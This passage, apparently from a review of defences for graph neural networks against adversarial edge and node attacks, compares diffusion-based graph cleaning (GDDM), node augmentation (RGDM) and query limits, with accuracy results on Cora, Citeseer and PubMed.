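Diffusion-based cleaning learns what normal graphs look like and removes edges that don't fit, whereas a filter applies one rule to every edge. During training, GDDM, the method in *Graph Defense Diffusion Model*, deletes the edges of a clean graph step by step until none remain, and a network learns to put them back, guided by how many edges each node should have.

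To clean an attacked graph, GDDM starts from an empty one and adds edges back in steps. At each step it keeps only the edges that also occur in the attacked graph:

$$A^t \leftarrow A' \odot A^t.$$

Here $A'$ is the attacked adjacency matrix, $A^t$ is the graph under construction, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Finally, GDDM removes the edges with the most dissimilar endpoints if at least one endpoint has few links.

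The multiplication is essential because without it the diffusion model produced a different network altogether, and accuracy on Cora was 32.5% at every attack strength. But the multiplication also means that GDDM can only remove edges. If an attacker deletes a link, as RL-S2V did in the citation networks, GDDM can't restore it.

The table gives accuracy on the nodes that Nettack targeted, with no edges added and with five added per target. DiffSP, the diffusion-based method of Luo and colleagues, ran out of memory on PubMed.

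| Defence | Cora, 0 | Cora, 5 | Citeseer, 0 | Citeseer, 5 | PubMed, 0 | PubMed, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 57.6% | 83.1% | 43.3% | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| Jaccard filter | 78.9% | 63.2% | 82.7% | 52.5% | 87.7% | 83.5% |
| DiffSP | 82.1% | 74.5% | 84.7% | 78.5% | – | – |
| GDDM, targets known | 82.0% | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| GDDM, targets unknown | 80.8% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 86.8% | 77.4% |

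GDDM's best results come from a version that is given a list of the nodes the attacker chose and rebuilds only the edges around them. An owner rarely has such a list. Without it, GDDM lowers clean accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the simple filter does better under attack on Cora and PubMed. GDDM keeps a large advantage only on Citeseer.

GDDM also needs a clean graph, which limits its use. An owner who has a clean copy of the attacked network has little reason to repair the attacked one. The PubMed test is more realistic because it used a diffusion model trained on Cora, without retraining. This works only between similar networks. A model trained on small molecules reached 69.7% on PubMed, compared with 86.9% for the one trained on Cora. The main tests use two attacks that edit edges, Nettack and GraD, so they don't show how GDDM handles fake nodes or an attacker who knows how the defence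 works.

#### Adding nodes instead of removing edges

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds labelled nodes to the attacked graph and doesn't need a clean copy of it. An autoencoder learns to represent each node and its edges while ignoring connections that seem unreliable. A diffusion model then generates new representations, which the decoder turns into nodes with features, labels and links to real nodes. The attacker's edges stay in place, but the classifier gets more training examples and more reliable connections.

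The main test used Metattack, with the number of edge changes equal to 25% of the graph's original edge count. On Cora, RGDM raised a plain GCN's accuracy under this attack from 47.5% to 61.4%. It raised the accuracy of SG-GSR, a GNN that already resists such attacks well, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on four networks.

RGDM also raises accuracy on clean graphs, by 0.4 to 1.7 points for the GCN and 0.2 to 2.6 points for SG-GSR. On PubMed, SG-GSR gains more on the clean graph than on the attacked one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having more labelled data rather than from specific protection against attack.

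Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the generator and the classifier and can alter the final graph, including the links of the new nodes. On Cora, SG-GSR was 77.8% accurate under this attack with RGDM and 74.8% without it. When the attacker also computed gradients through the edge selection, the figures were 76.9% and 74.5%. RGDM still improved accuracy on all four networks, but they caution that a stronger adaptive attack might remove this advantage. They used gradients throughout, so a search without gradients would need a separate test.

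### Limiting queries and hiding scores

A platform can also restrict what an attacker learns, for instance by returning labels without scores or capping the number of queries. Neither measure changes the model's predictions, so clean accuracy stays the same, but honest users also lose information, such as whether a prediction is uncertain.

The main experiments on RIGBD, PRAETORIAN, GDDM and RGDM don't test such limits. The closest evidence comes from attacks that already work under them. Dai and colleagues trained RL-S2V on labels alone, and on Cora it still did almost as much damage as the best possible single deletions, so hiding the scores would not have stopped it. ReWatt, the rewiring attack, also needs only labels, as does EvA when it attacks many nodes at once.

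Hiding the victim's scores would do more to weaken attacks whose reward is a change in loss. Even rounding the scores to one decimal place would hide the effect of a useful edit that lowers the victim's confidence from 0.900 to 0.896. GA2C, the earlier version of G2A2C, became much weaker when its reward depended on accuracy instead of loss. An attacker who knows the scores are hidden can switch to a method that uses labels.

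A query cap hinders attacks that need many queries far more than those that need few. If each account may make 100 queries a day, one account would take about 180 years to make the 6.55 million queries estimated for G²-SNIA, which trains an agent to choose a fake node's words. The 2018 genetic algorithm would need ten days per target, and the bandit attack, which uses 50 queries, would finish within a day. An attacker with many accounts could work faster, unless the platform recognises that the queries come from the same attacker.

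Query limits do not stop attacks that never query the target model, such as random-graph backdoors, NIPA's poisoned nodes and fake documents designed on a surrogate. The owner has to stop these by controlling what enters the graph.
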